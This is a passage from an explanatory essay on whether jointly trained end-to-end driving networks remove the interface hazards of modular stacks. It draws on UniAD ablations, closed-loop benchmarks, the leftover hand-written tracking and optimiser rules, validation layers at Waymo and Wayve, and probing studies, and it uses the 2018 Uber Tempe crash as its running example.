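UniAD turns images from several cameras into a grid of features seen from above. A tracking module and a mapping module read the grid and produce queries. Each query is a list of 256 numbers that represents one object or road element. A motion module uses the queries to forecast paths, an occupancy module forecasts which areas will be occupied, and a planner proposes the car's own path. Hu and colleagues still call the queries "interfaces". Engineers fixed the queries' size, but training determined what most of the numbers mean.

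Hu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that leave out one part at a time, to find out what each module contributed. They used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives.

| Model | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner without the other tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
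| All five modules | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The full model's collision rate is little more than half that of the planner alone. But the experiment varied which tasks the model performed and didn't compare the same modules trained jointly and separately, so it can't show what joint training added. The planner-only version is the closest in the table to a monolithic model, and it did worse than the versions with named modules. Part of the last improvement may also come from a hand-written collision-avoidance step that runs after the network.

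UniAD was not fully jointly trained either. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where UniAD was developed, shows that the team froze the part that builds the overhead grid before training the rest end to end. The planning error could change how later modules used the grid, but not what the grid contained.

The test was also weak because it was open-loop. The researchers compared planned paths with a recording but never carried out the plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each plan and the model must plan again from the resulting situation. *HiP-AD* (2025) lists UniAD's results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that combines progress along a route with penalties for collisions and other violations. UniAD scored 45.8 out of 100 and completed 16 percent of routes successfully. An older model, TCP, strayed more than twice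 as far from the recorded paths but scored 59.9, though it was trained with extra guidance from an expert driving program. *Lao Siji* (2026) also found only a weak link between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving.

### Closed-loop and gradient tests from 2025 and 2026

A clean test of joint training would keep the network, dataset and routes the same and change only whether the driving error is used to train perception. Most of the large gains in recent work come from comparisons that do not isolate this change.

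HiP-AD is a model whose perception and planning parts exchange information repeatedly. On 55 Bench2Drive routes, it scored 88.3 and succeeded on 72.7 percent of them. A version that finished perception before it began planning scored 73.2 and succeeded on 45.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues report a similar gain from unifying perception and planning, from 84.1 to 88.5 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users replay recorded movements and don't react to the car. With a stronger planner, the score rose from 86.7 to 89.5. However, they count UniAD among the "separate" designs. Both comparisons therefore concern when and how perception and planning communicate. They support the claim that passing information only from perception to planning loses something useful, but they don't isolate the effect of joint training.

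*BEVDriver* (2025) comes closer. It combines a perception encoder with a language model that plans the path. Its developers trained the encoder on perception tasks, then either froze it or kept training it with the rest of the model to reduce driving error. They tested both versions in the CARLA simulator on routes shorter than 150 metres.

| | Frozen encoder | Jointly trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
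| Route completed | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Infraction score (1 means no violations) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Driving score | 70.2 | 55.2 |

The jointly trained car got further but broke more rules or hit more things. The comparison is flawed because the developers dropped the training loss for traffic-light status in the joint version, which they suspect explains the extra infractions. If they are right, training on driving error alone did not make up for the missing traffic-light labels.

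Other researchers have cut individual training links while keeping the rest of a model the same, with mixed results:

- *ProDrive* (2026) pairs a planner with a module that forecasts how the surroundings will develop. Blocking the gradient from that module to the planner made the driving clearly worse.
- In *ForeDrive* (2026), planning improved when its error could adjust the shared image encoder. But blocking that error from the module that forecasts future scenes raised the NAVSIM score slightly, from 89.2 to 89.6.
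- *Beyond Planning* (2026) adds a learned controller after the planner. In closed-loop driving, cutting the controller's gradient to the planner made no difference beyond noise, while passing it on at full strength distorted the planned route and made the driving significantly worse.

The clearest benefit appears outside driving. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) tested a program that uses pictures of blocks to plan how to rearrange them. With sharp pictures, it found a valid plan in all 100 cases, whether or not planning errors could adjust perception. With blurred pictures, it found 59 valid plans when perception was frozen and 83 when planning errors could adjust it. This result fits the argument's prediction, since such adjustments matter most when perception is uncertain. But the program made them while planning, whereas a car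 normally drives with a network that is no longer being trained.

Joint training also has drawbacks. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied small networks for robots that move through crowds. Forecasting people's paths and planning the robot's own competed for the same parameters. Ordinary joint training gave a collision rate of 1.9 percent. The rate fell to 0.9 percent when they started from a jointly trained network, refined each skill in its own set of parameters and then merged the two sets. The competition was somewhat weaker in larger networks, so it may matter less in a car.

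A result for UniAD itself weakens the removal argument. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave UniAD a new training objective that scores possible speeds on several criteria. UniAD's driving score on a small set of test routes fell from 45.1 to 40.5. When the researchers also replaced the planner, the score rose to 59.4. They explain that the original planner compressed the whole scene into a single query, which lost information the new objective needed. UniAD thus had a lossy boundary inside a jointly trained network, and fixing it required a change to the design as well as the objective.

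Leaderboard results don't settle whether joint training removes interface hazards. *ETA* (2025) notes that modular and hybrid entries trailed end-to-end ones on a difficult CARLA leaderboard, but there were only a few entries, all with very low scores. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive's routes are short, that models see the test surroundings during training, and that some models learned from a much better expert driver than others.

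These experiments give good support to richer communication between perception and planning, but only patchy support to training every module on the driving error. Some developers have reached a similar conclusion. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a hybrid approach that trains perception separately, where labelled data is plentiful, and trains only prediction and planning together.

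### Why road-safety records can't settle it

Crash records would be more persuasive than simulator scores, but no public record isolates the effect of architecture. Nebot and Berrio Perez see early signs from commercial use that end-to-end learning copes well with rare situations, but the deployments they describe differ in more than architecture. In Austin, Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, radar and cameras within a defined service area, while Tesla's use only cameras and began carrying passengers in 2025 with a safety driver on board.

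Waymo also trains its model end to end, so comparing it with Tesla would not compare a modular stack with a jointly trained one. Comparing Tesla's cars before and after its 2024 switch to a single network would hold the sensors roughly constant. But human drivers supervised both versions and prevented some crashes, and the switch may have coincided with other changes. A fair test would run modular and jointly trained software in the same cars on the same roads, with the same supervision and comparable training data.

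### What happens to the track reset

Joint training affects the two Tempe rules differently. It can remove the track reset completely. In UniAD, each tracked object keeps a query that the network updates from frame to frame, as Hu and colleagues explain in their supplement. A change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" doesn't by itself erase the query, although a fixed threshold still determines when to drop a track.

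But removing the reset doesn't guarantee that the network will use an object's past. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier diffusion planners, which refine a random first guess into a path, because many of them work from a single frame. Such a planner may be jointly trained from camera to path, but it starts afresh with every image, which for a pedestrian's direction of travel amounts to resetting the track in every frame.

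When Zhao and colleagues gave their models a memory of earlier frames, the NAVSIM score rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. It rose by another 0.8 points after they also corrected a mismatch between old and new information. History could still be important despite the small gain from adding memory, because NAVSIM averages over many scenes and a single frame is probably enough to drive well in most of them.

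Training also works on averages. Suppose an object's history changes the right action in one scene out of 10,000, and ignoring it there adds ten times the typical loss. The average loss rises by 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1 percent. That is a weak training signal for building a reliable memory for such scenes, and developers could easily mistake the difference for noise between training runs. A network can therefore carry history well enough for ordinary traffic and still lose it in a rare scene where the error is fatal.

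### What happens to the braking delay

Uber used action suppression because of false alarms, which are a problem in any architecture. A car that brakes hard for every possible obstacle will often do so needlessly, but waiting for certainty will sometimes make it brake too late.

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and F the cost of braking hard for nothing. Driving on has an expected cost of p × M, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Braking is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

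p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed obstacle is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 percent. At p = 2 percent, the expected harm is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 from driving on and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from braking, so the car should brake. During its one-second delay, Uber's software behaved as if the threshold were 100 percent. Waiting can make sense if it provides better evidence, but in Tempe the delay used up most of the time left for braking.

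A jointly trained model need not contain such a rule or any written threshold, but training still gives it a threshold. For example, a network might be unable to tell 1,000 recorded scenes apart. In 20 of them, the obstacle was real and the driver braked. In the other 980, the driver drove on. A network that learns to choose the likelier action will drive on, because it brakes only when real obstacles make up more than half of such scenes. To lower the threshold to 1 percent, engineers have to count each braking example 99 times. The braking examples then have a total weight of 20 × 99 = 1,980 against 980 for driving on, so the network brakes.

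The frequency of examples has the same effect as their weight. If w is the weight on each braking example and r is how common such examples are in the training data compared with the road, the network brakes when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + w × r)

| Real-obstacle scenes in the training data | Weight of each braking example | Network brakes when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| As common as on the road | 1 | 50% |
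| As common as on the road | 99 | 1% |
| A tenth as common | 99 | 9.2% |
| Ten times as common | 9.9 | 1% |

In the third row, the engineers chose the correct weight, but their data contained too few real obstacles, so the car now drives on at p = 2 percent without anyone having decided that it should.

In real training, most models output a path rather than a choice between two actions, and the recordings show what drivers did, which isn't always what they should have done. If cautious drivers slowed down in all 1,000 scenes, the network would learn their caution. Elluswamy considers this an advantage because, he argues, the choice between braking early and braking late depends on human preferences that vary with the situation and that engineers can't write down well. That may be true, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards then depends on whose driving the company recorded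 and which recordings it kept.

Many developers train a model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards for good results. Nebot and Berrio Perez list safety margins and smoothness among the rewards. A designer who decides how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the penalty for harsh braking is choosing M and F again.

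Joint training can still reduce missed obstacles and false alarms at the same time. If the network uses details that a hand-written interface would have dropped, it can better tell real obstacles from false ones. Fewer scenes are then ambiguous, although the system still needs a threshold for those that are.

### Which steps hold, and with what data

The claim that hand-chosen interfaces discard needed information is true of any interface that sends the same message for two situations requiring different actions. The claim about separate objectives is also sound, but the crowd-robot results show that shared training can make tasks interfere. Whether training on the driving error leads the network to select the right information depends on its inputs, its internal design and, above all, its training data.

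The data must include sequences long enough to show the relevant past, and enough scenes in which that past changes what the car should do, including some that otherwise look alike. Chen and colleagues warn of causal confusion, in which a model that imitates drivers relies on a misleading correlation. If everyone who crosses the road in the recordings does so at a crosswalk, a network could learn to brake for painted stripes with people near them. It would do well on similar recordings but fail to brake for people crossing in the middle of a block.

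Rare and dangerous scenes also need enough weight in training. HiP-AD succeeded in more than 80 percent of Bench2Drive's overtaking and emergency-braking scenarios, but in only 40 percent of those where it had to give way to an emergency vehicle coming from behind. The paper attributes this to imbalanced data. Two older models with much lower overall scores succeeded in 50 percent, so the improvement in overall scores did not extend to this case.

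Tesla tries to correct such imbalances by searching its fleet's driving for unusual events. Elluswamy described three methods: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and comparisons of the model's predictions with what happened. Triggers bring back some of the difficulty of writing interfaces by hand, because engineers have to think of a situation before they can search for it. The comparisons can find situations that nobody listed, but only if a car in the fleet has encountered them and the model's prediction was visibly wrong.

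The fourth step, that removing the interface removes the hazard, therefore doesn't follow from the other three. Joint training can remove a written rule such as the track reset, but it removes the danger behind the rule only in situations that the training data covers well enough for the lost information to affect training. For the Tempe crash, the data would need recordings or simulations of people pushing bicycles across dark roads away from crosswalks, with enough examples, or enough weight on them, to affect an average over millions of ordinary scenes.

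## Hand-written rules that remain in jointly trained stacks

Joint training can change only the parts of a driving system that are inside the network during training. The system also needs code that decides which objects to remember, turns a planned path into steering, and stops the car when the plan looks dangerous. Engineers still write much of this code by hand. Outsiders can't inspect Tesla's or Wayve's software to count these rules, so the most detailed evidence comes from research models. The rules in UniAD, a modular end-to-end model from 2023, are public, including their exact numerical values.

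### Starting and dropping tracks in UniAD

Hu and colleagues describe UniAD's tracker as working "without non-differentiable post-processing". A step is non-differentiable if no useful gradient can pass through it, as when a program keeps or deletes an object by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. UniAD matches new boxes to old tracks with learned queries, so the description fits that step, but the model still uses thresholds at inference.

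Hu and colleagues list the tracker's hand-written rules in their supplement. Each query has a classification score, which measures the network's confidence that the query represents a real object. A new object needs a score of 0.4 to get a track. The tracker deletes an existing track once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so a brief occlusion doesn't end the track. Modular stacks use rules of the same form. One conventional tracker in the ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, requires a score of 0.6 to start a track and by default deletes it after 30 frames without a match.

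UniAD's tracker followed a different rule during training, keeping a query if its predicted box overlapped closely enough with a human-labelled one. Labelled boxes are not available on the road, so the developers used the score there instead. The training sequences were also only five frames long, about two seconds of driving, too short for a track to appear, fade and reach the deletion limit. Training on the driving error therefore could not adjust the 0.35 score threshold or the two-second limit, or prepare the rest of the network to cope with a deletion.

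A change of label doesn't erase a query, so the Tempe track reset can't occur here in its original form. Fading confidence can have the same effect, however. Suppose UniAD is unsure about a woman pushing a bicycle at night and gives her these invented scores:

| Time | Score | What the tracker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.46 | Starts a track |
| 0.5 s | 0.33 | Keeps the track, starts counting |
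| 1.0 s | 0.31 | Keeps counting |
| 1.5 s | 0.34 | Keeps counting |
| 2.0 s | 0.32 | Keeps counting |
| 2.5 s | 0.33 | Deletes the track after two seconds |
| 3.0 s | 0.38 | Nothing, since a new track needs 0.4 |
| 3.5 s | 0.42 | Starts a new track with no history |

If her score at 1.5 seconds had been 0.35 instead of 0.34, the tracker would have restarted the count and kept her history. At 3.0 seconds, her score is high enough to keep an existing track but too low to start a new one, so she has no track.

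The planner may still respond to her, because it also uses the overhead grid of features, which combines several frames. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the planner's attention was strong at two vehicles that the tracker had missed. This is encouraging, but it is a single scene, and strong attention to the vehicles does not show that they changed the plan.

Learned tracking didn't make broken object histories rare either. On the nuScenes validation drives, UniAD gave a known object a new identity 906 times, compared with 936 times for a conventional tracker that Hu and colleagues rebuilt on similar image features.

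### Adjusting the path after the network

UniAD's planner outputs six points, half a second apart. A hand-written optimiser then moves these points away from areas that the occupancy module expects to be occupied. Hu and colleagues apply it "in inference only", so the network never learns what happens to its plans. With their published settings, and if the first term is a squared distance, the optimiser minimises this cost for each point:

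cost = (distance moved from the network's point)² + 5 × sum of [exp(−d² ÷ 2) ÷ √(2π)]

The sum covers all occupied grid cells within 5 metres, and d is the distance to each cell in metres. A single occupied cell pushes a point 1 metre away by about 0.5 metres, a point 2 metres away by 0.2 metres, and a point 3 metres away by 3 centimetres. Cells are about half a metre wide, so a car fills around 30 of them and a pedestrian one or two. The formula therefore tends to give pedestrians a smaller margin than cars.

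The optimiser also depends on the tracker, because the occupancy map it uses merges the forecasts for each tracked object. The woman in the table therefore has no forecast at 3.0 seconds, and the optimiser can't move the path away from her. Two written rules that look harmless separately combine to cause this problem, much as they did in Uber's software.

On recorded drives, the optimiser lowered the collision rate from 0.30 to 0.13 percent at one second and from 1.39 to 1.05 percent at three seconds, while the paths strayed slightly further from the human driver's. But *ActiveAD* (2024) points out that UniAD's collision metric counts only collisions with vehicles, so these figures can't show whether the optimiser protects pedestrians.

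Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, have since found a side effect in closed-loop tests of seven models on right-angle turns, using simulators built from real drives. UniAD's network produced a smooth curve, but the optimiser often moved single points by more than a metre and left a kink, because its cost function has no term linking neighbouring points. It also didn't use the drivable area that UniAD detects. When it moved a point by more than a metre, it took the plan off that area in 4.6 percent of cases and brought it back in 0.6 percent. The kinks were as common in successful turns as in failed ones, so they probably don't explain UniAD's failures. Still, the optimiser worked as written and made some plans worse because it lacked information available elsewhere in the model, which fits the definition of an interface hazard.

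Adding an optimiser after a neural planner was common in 2023. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several planners built this way. Some newer models have dropped both the optimiser and the object tracks. According to Gao and colleagues, DrivoR generates 64 candidate plans directly from image features, and a learned scorer chooses one. AutoVLA assembles its plan from a fixed set of half-second motions.

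Such a model has no tracker and therefore no track-deletion rule, but it may also lack memory. AutoVLA makes each plan independently of the last. In junctions, its planned position three seconds ahead jumped by a median of 0.30 metres between plans in one simulator and 0.66 metres in another, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 metres for a model that replans equally often. These jumps were no larger in failed turns, so they don't explain the failures either.

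Gao and colleagues' model uses the network's path, but a hand-written layer sets the speed along it and includes rules for taking over. Engineers can therefore remove rules from one part of a system while adding them to another.

### From a planned path to steering

Every model that outputs a path needs a controller to follow it, and both must interpret the path the same way. Gao and colleagues found that the code connecting UniAD to one simulator started the plan 0.73 metres too far forward and gave wrong headings beyond 90 degrees. The simulator's controller also mixed up the heading it was supposed to follow. Correcting the connecting code didn't change UniAD's score beyond noise, but the errors were a familiar type, in which two working programs interpret a coordinate differently.

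The choice of which part of the plan to follow made a clearer difference. Gao and colleagues ran the same network with two controllers, one that followed the first second of each plan and one that followed the part between one and two seconds ahead. The table shows how many turns the car completed cleanly with each.

| Test | Follows first second | Follows 1 to 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Turns driven normally | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
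| Car rotated 4° towards the outside | 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Car rotated 4° towards the inside | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Turns where the car had run wide | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The controller that looks further ahead carries out more of each correction, which keeps the car from running wide in some turns but makes it cut the corner in others. The first controller completed all the normal turns and failed all the wide ones, so the test can't show which controller is better overall. But it does show that the same trained network fails in different places depending on which second of its plan the controller follows. Joint training that ends at the path can't correct for this.

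### Handing over to a human

Wayve (2026) calls the rides it launched with Uber in London in September "supervised". Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars run under private-hire licences that require a human on board, although Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May.

Joint training adjusts the network's parameters but not a supervisor's attention or reaction time, so engineers still have to decide what triggers an alert, how much time the supervisor gets and what the car does in the meantime. In Tempe, Uber's system was designed to wait one second and alert the supervisor only after the wait was over.

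### Validation layers at Waymo and Wayve

A validation layer is a more deliberate addition, meant to catch the network's errors. In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from its driving model. In August 2026, Waymo added that the layer uses AI and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

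Waymo doesn't explain in either post what the car does after a rejection, which sensors the layer uses or how often it intervenes. It is also unclear how independent the check is. According to the December post, the World Decoder generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and the model's readable objects support safety checks while driving. If the validation layer relies mainly on these outputs, a pedestrian the sensor-fusion module misses will be absent from both the plan and the check. But Waymo described the layer as "independent" in August, which suggests that it may well receive other information.

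Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record reflects the whole system, so it can't show how much the validation layer contributes.

Less is public about Wayve. Understanding AI found no details of the "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram. The closest match was a 2024 Wayve post describing an "Emergency Reflex subsystem" that the company improves with simulation and could equip with other types of sensors. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that the company can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture has to be safe by design while remaining end-to-end. The safety sub-system sounds more like part of the learned system than an outside check, but the public descriptions don't settle the question.

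Carmakers may also add their own check. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that Wayve and the chipmaker Qualcomm offer Wayve's driving model together with Qualcomm's active safety software. If both can command the brakes, engineers need a rule for which has priority. Uber and Volvo lacked such a rule in 2018, and Volvo's City Safety is still the better-documented example of a second system that could have overridden the first.

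### The checker's dilemma

A validation layer that can override the planner needs its own perception of the scene, because otherwise it will share many of the planner's mistakes. Its perception will sometimes conflict with the planner's, so engineers have to write a rule for what happens then. This rule is a new interface that adds its own false alarms and delays.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the checker is very accurate. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous plan in 100 of every million encounters with pedestrians. The checker catches 99 of these and wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of the safe plans, or about 1,000. Only 99 of its 1,099 rejections, or 9 percent, are then correct. The car should still brake when the checker rejects a plan, since 9 percent is well above the 1 percent braking threshold in the earlier example. But passengers would find the checker wrong ten times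 out of eleven, and engineers would be tempted to make it wait for confirmation, as Uber did.

For example, a car may approach a man who is walking towards the kerb at 1.2 m/s. He is 40 metres ahead, 2.3 metres to the side of the car's path and 0.8 metres from the kerb. The planner predicts from his posture that he will stop, and outputs a plan to drive on. The checker does not use posture, and projects his measured movement forward in a straight line. It calculates that he will enter the car's path in 1.9 seconds, before the car has passed, and rejects the plan.

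He will reach the kerb in about 0.7 seconds, and the sensors need perhaps another 0.3 seconds to show whether he has stopped, so the car could settle the disagreement by waiting a second. The table shows how hard the car would then have to brake to stop before reaching him if he steps out, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

| What the car does when planner and checker disagree | Braking needed at 50 km/h | Braking needed at 72 km/h |
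|---|---|---|
| Obeys the checker at once | 2.4 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Slows at 2 m/s² for a second, then decides | 2.6 m/s² | 7.7 m/s² |
| Keeps its speed for a second, then decides | 3.7 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² |

At 50 km/h, all three rules leave enough room to stop. Slowing a little reduces the car's speed by only 7 km/h if the man stays on the pavement, so it looks like a sensible compromise. At 72 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for a second can no longer stop in time, since the Volvo in Tempe could brake at only about 9 m/s² on a dry road. The one-second wait would pass every test at city speeds and then fail on a faster road. A better rule would take speed and distance into account, but engineers would have more to specify and could make more mistakes.

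The checker could also block the safer action. If the man steps out late, the planner might propose swerving across a solid centre line into an empty lane. A checker that enforces traffic laws without exception would reject the swerve. Waymo presumably ranks avoiding a collision above obeying lane markings, but it hasn't described how its layer resolves such conflicts.

An override can also leave the car in a position that the network handles badly. Gao and colleagues rotated cars by 4 degrees as they entered junctions. Three models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed when the rotation was toward the side to which each was sensitive. Holding a wrong plan for half a second in the junction turned the car by a similar amount. A checker that only brakes in a straight line would rarely cause such a rotation, but one that substitutes its own steering might.

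### Whether a small interface is safer

Defenders of validation layers can reply that this new interface is small, explicit and testable. The layer receives a trajectory and returns a verdict. Engineers can write down what each verdict means, replay recorded trajectories and count the wrong rejections without understanding how the planner works. In the example with the man at the kerb, simple arithmetic gave the speed at which the waiting rule fails.

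Gao and colleagues tested their speed layer by running their model with and without it. Removing the layer lowered the model's score in one simulator from 0.908 to 0.785 but barely changed the share of turns passed. They also added the layer to another model, whose results stayed about the same. Such an experiment is much harder with an interaction inside a network, which has no agreed boundary at which to remove it. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash also support the defenders of hand-written rules, since its comparatively simple braking system usually avoided the collision.

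The reply is stronger for the checker's output than for its input. The output is a simple verdict, but the input may come from a large perception network with hidden interactions of its own. Waymo's layer uses AI and, according to the company, reasoning inspired by generative AI, which may help it recognise that a man is about to stop at the kerb. But the more the checker has to infer people's intentions, the more it resembles the planner, and the harder it is to list the situations in which it will be wrong. A checker that uses only measured distances and speeds is much easier to analyse, but it will brake for many people who were not going to cross.

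## Evidence of unsafe interactions inside trained driving networks

The more of a driving system engineers train instead of writing by hand, the less able they are to predict when it will fail. Critics cite this in reply to the claim that end-to-end learning removes interface hazards. They say joint training leaves the dangerous interactions in place and removes the written rules that would have let engineers find them. For years they argued mostly from principle, but in 2026 several research groups published measurements from inside trained driving networks.

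### The black-box objection

Waymo warned in an August 2026 post that networks which turn camera pixels directly into steering commands risk "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, went further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He gave no test results, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo because of its long head start. Waymo accepts part of the argument for end-to-end learning, writing in the same post that data should determine what is relevant, in place of "brittle human priors", but it objects to trusting a trained network without an outside check.

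Mobileye published a more detailed case three years earlier in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, by its chief technology officer and chief executive (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023). They would require that regulators be able to see and influence a self-driving system's trade-offs, such as how fast a car passes parked vehicles when a child might run out between them. Engineers should also be able to correct a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the driving worse, and on this point they called end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare". They doubted, too, that a single network could go long enough between failures.

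Much of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's evidence came from the language models of 2023, so their point about failure rates is now the most outdated. They still make it in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), which argues that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. Mobileye also names shortcut learning, or reliance on misleading correlations, as a problem.

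In Mobileye's slides, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer the promise that end-to-end systems need no "glue code" (hand-written code between modules) with the phrase "Glue code shifted to offline". They presumably mean that engineers still write rules, but use them to select and correct training data. The braking example supports them, since the weight and frequency of examples set the network's threshold. However, Mobileye sells a competing system.

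People outside the driving companies also raise this objection. In junkoyoshidaparis' newsletter article *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University calls end-to-end learning "seductive" but "dangerous for safety". He grants that it removes programmers' mistakes and labelling errors, but he worries that people can't interpret what a learned system has computed ("You have no idea what you're looking at"). He wants a layer in the middle that engineers can "wiretap". Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, says in the same article that finding the source of a fault becomes "just short of impossible". He also thinks a single large network has more room for shortcuts than a chain of small modules.

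Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, proposed as a compromise a modular end-to-end model in which training adapts the interfaces between perception, fusion and planning. When an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were, he had no good answer, according to junkoyoshidaparis. Interpretability matters here because training can change what a module's output means, which makes the module's name a poor guide to that output.

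### Three readings of "hides"

The claim that end-to-end learning hides interface hazards has at least three readings, and each calls for a different response from engineers.

A failure found in a modular driving system can persist, unnamed, in an end-to-end network. For example, the network might learn to discount an object's past positions whenever the object's appearance becomes ambiguous, which would have the same effect as a track reset even though nobody programmed one. Engineers could test the network against a list of the modular system's failures.

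A driving function can remain after its module is removed, and fail in a new way. Every driver has to anticipate what other road users will do, so a network without a prediction module must still do this in some form. It might do so too late or from the wrong cues, and a list of the failures known from modular systems would miss these errors.

On the mildest reading, failures become rarer, but engineers can't find the cause of those that remain. A car could then be safer than its predecessor but still hard to repair or certify.

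### Two stacks that drive identically

Suppose engineers train a monolithic network to copy a modular stack that contains Uber's track reset, until both give the same steering and braking commands for every possible sensor input. Both cars would have hit Elaine Herzberg, and they would be equally dangerous in every other situation. Removing interfaces is therefore not enough by itself to remove a hazard.

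They differ in how engineers can find the danger. With the modular stack, an engineer can read the reset rule, work out that a relabelled pedestrian will look stationary to the prediction software, and build a test for it. With the monolithic network, someone has to come across the failure. If it appears in one scene out of a million and engineers test random scenes, the chance of missing it in n tests is

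(1 − 1 ÷ 1,000,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent only after about 3 million tests. Engineers could search far more efficiently if they had a reason to suspect relabelling.

Repairs also differ in how much they affect. Deleting the reset rule affects only objects whose label changes. Retraining the network on scenes with ambiguous objects might also change how it treats parked lorries or roundabouts, so engineers would have to repeat many other tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had this difficulty in mind.

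No real modular stack and end-to-end network match on every input, but the two could drive identically in 100,000 test scenes and differ anywhere else. Engineers could still use the written rule to predict how the modular stack will treat a relabelled pedestrian outside the tests, while the network might do better or worse. Proponents of joint training can reasonably hope for better, since training on good driving does not particularly encourage a network to learn a reset.

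The modular stack isn't transparent either. Its detector is usually a neural network, so engineers can see at the interface that it labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but they can't tell why.

### Probing networks before simulated collisions

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) examines how three small networks use information about other vehicles. All three learned from Waymo's collection of recorded traffic, which is divided into nine-second scenes with ten time steps per second.

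| Network | How it learned | Time steps it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copying recorded drivers' actions | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Driving in simulation for rewards | 1 |
| SMART (imitation learning) | Predicting the recorded paths of several vehicles | 11 |

The three networks receive data about nearby vehicles and the road, but no camera images, so the experiments don't cover perception. They concern the interaction between anticipating other vehicles and planning the car's own path. None of the networks has a separate prediction module.

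The researchers used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to test what information can be read from it. They divided the 100 by 100 metre area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of 12.5-metre squares. A probe was trained to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. Because a probe can work out some of this by itself, the researchers trained another on the raw inputs for comparison. The difference between the two probes' performance indicates what the network has added.

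The probes' F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false answers. In the behaviour-cloning network, probes for other vehicles scored below 0.10, while probes for the car's own future position scored above 0.50. The network's gain over raw inputs was largest for the near future. After training on 10,000 scenes, the gain was 0.07 at one second and under 0.02 at four seconds. More training data helped the networks give less weight to distant vehicles, but they still gave weight to nearby vehicles that were moving away as well as those that were approaching.

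For simulated collisions, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's signal in each square shortly before impact with its average over whole drives. In the behaviour-cloning network, the signal was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before a collision, and became concentrated around the car only in the last second (ten steps). The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse. The researchers did not report this test for SMART.

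They conclude that both networks fail to emphasise the relevant vehicle early enough to avoid the crash. Whether one second is enough time to stop depends on speed. A car travelling at v metres per second is v metres from the obstacle one second before impact, and braking at 7 m/s² it needs v² ÷ 14 metres to stop. If it braked without delay, it could still stop short of a fixed obstacle from up to 14 m/s (50 km/h). From 20 m/s (72 km/h), it would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

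Two features of the analysis make the lateness harder to interpret. First, it includes only drives that ended in a collision, so it omits cases in which the network detected the danger early and avoided it. A comparison with near misses would show whether an early signal distinguishes them from collisions. Second, the grid is centred on the car's present position. A collision four seconds away is 40 metres ahead at 10 m/s and 20 metres ahead at 5 m/s. Even perfect early predictions would therefore spread over several squares when averaged over many collisions, while predictions in the last second would cluster near the car. This may explain some of the early blur.

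In another test, which did not depend on probes, the researchers removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. The effect shrank with more training data. Recorded traffic contains few cars driving alone, so the networks had apparently learned to rely on other vehicles, perhaps as a sign of where the road goes. Nobody had specified this dependence, and the researchers found it only because they tested an empty road. In a modular stack, an engineer could at least look for it by checking whether the lane-following code reads the object list.

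### Changing a prediction inside the network

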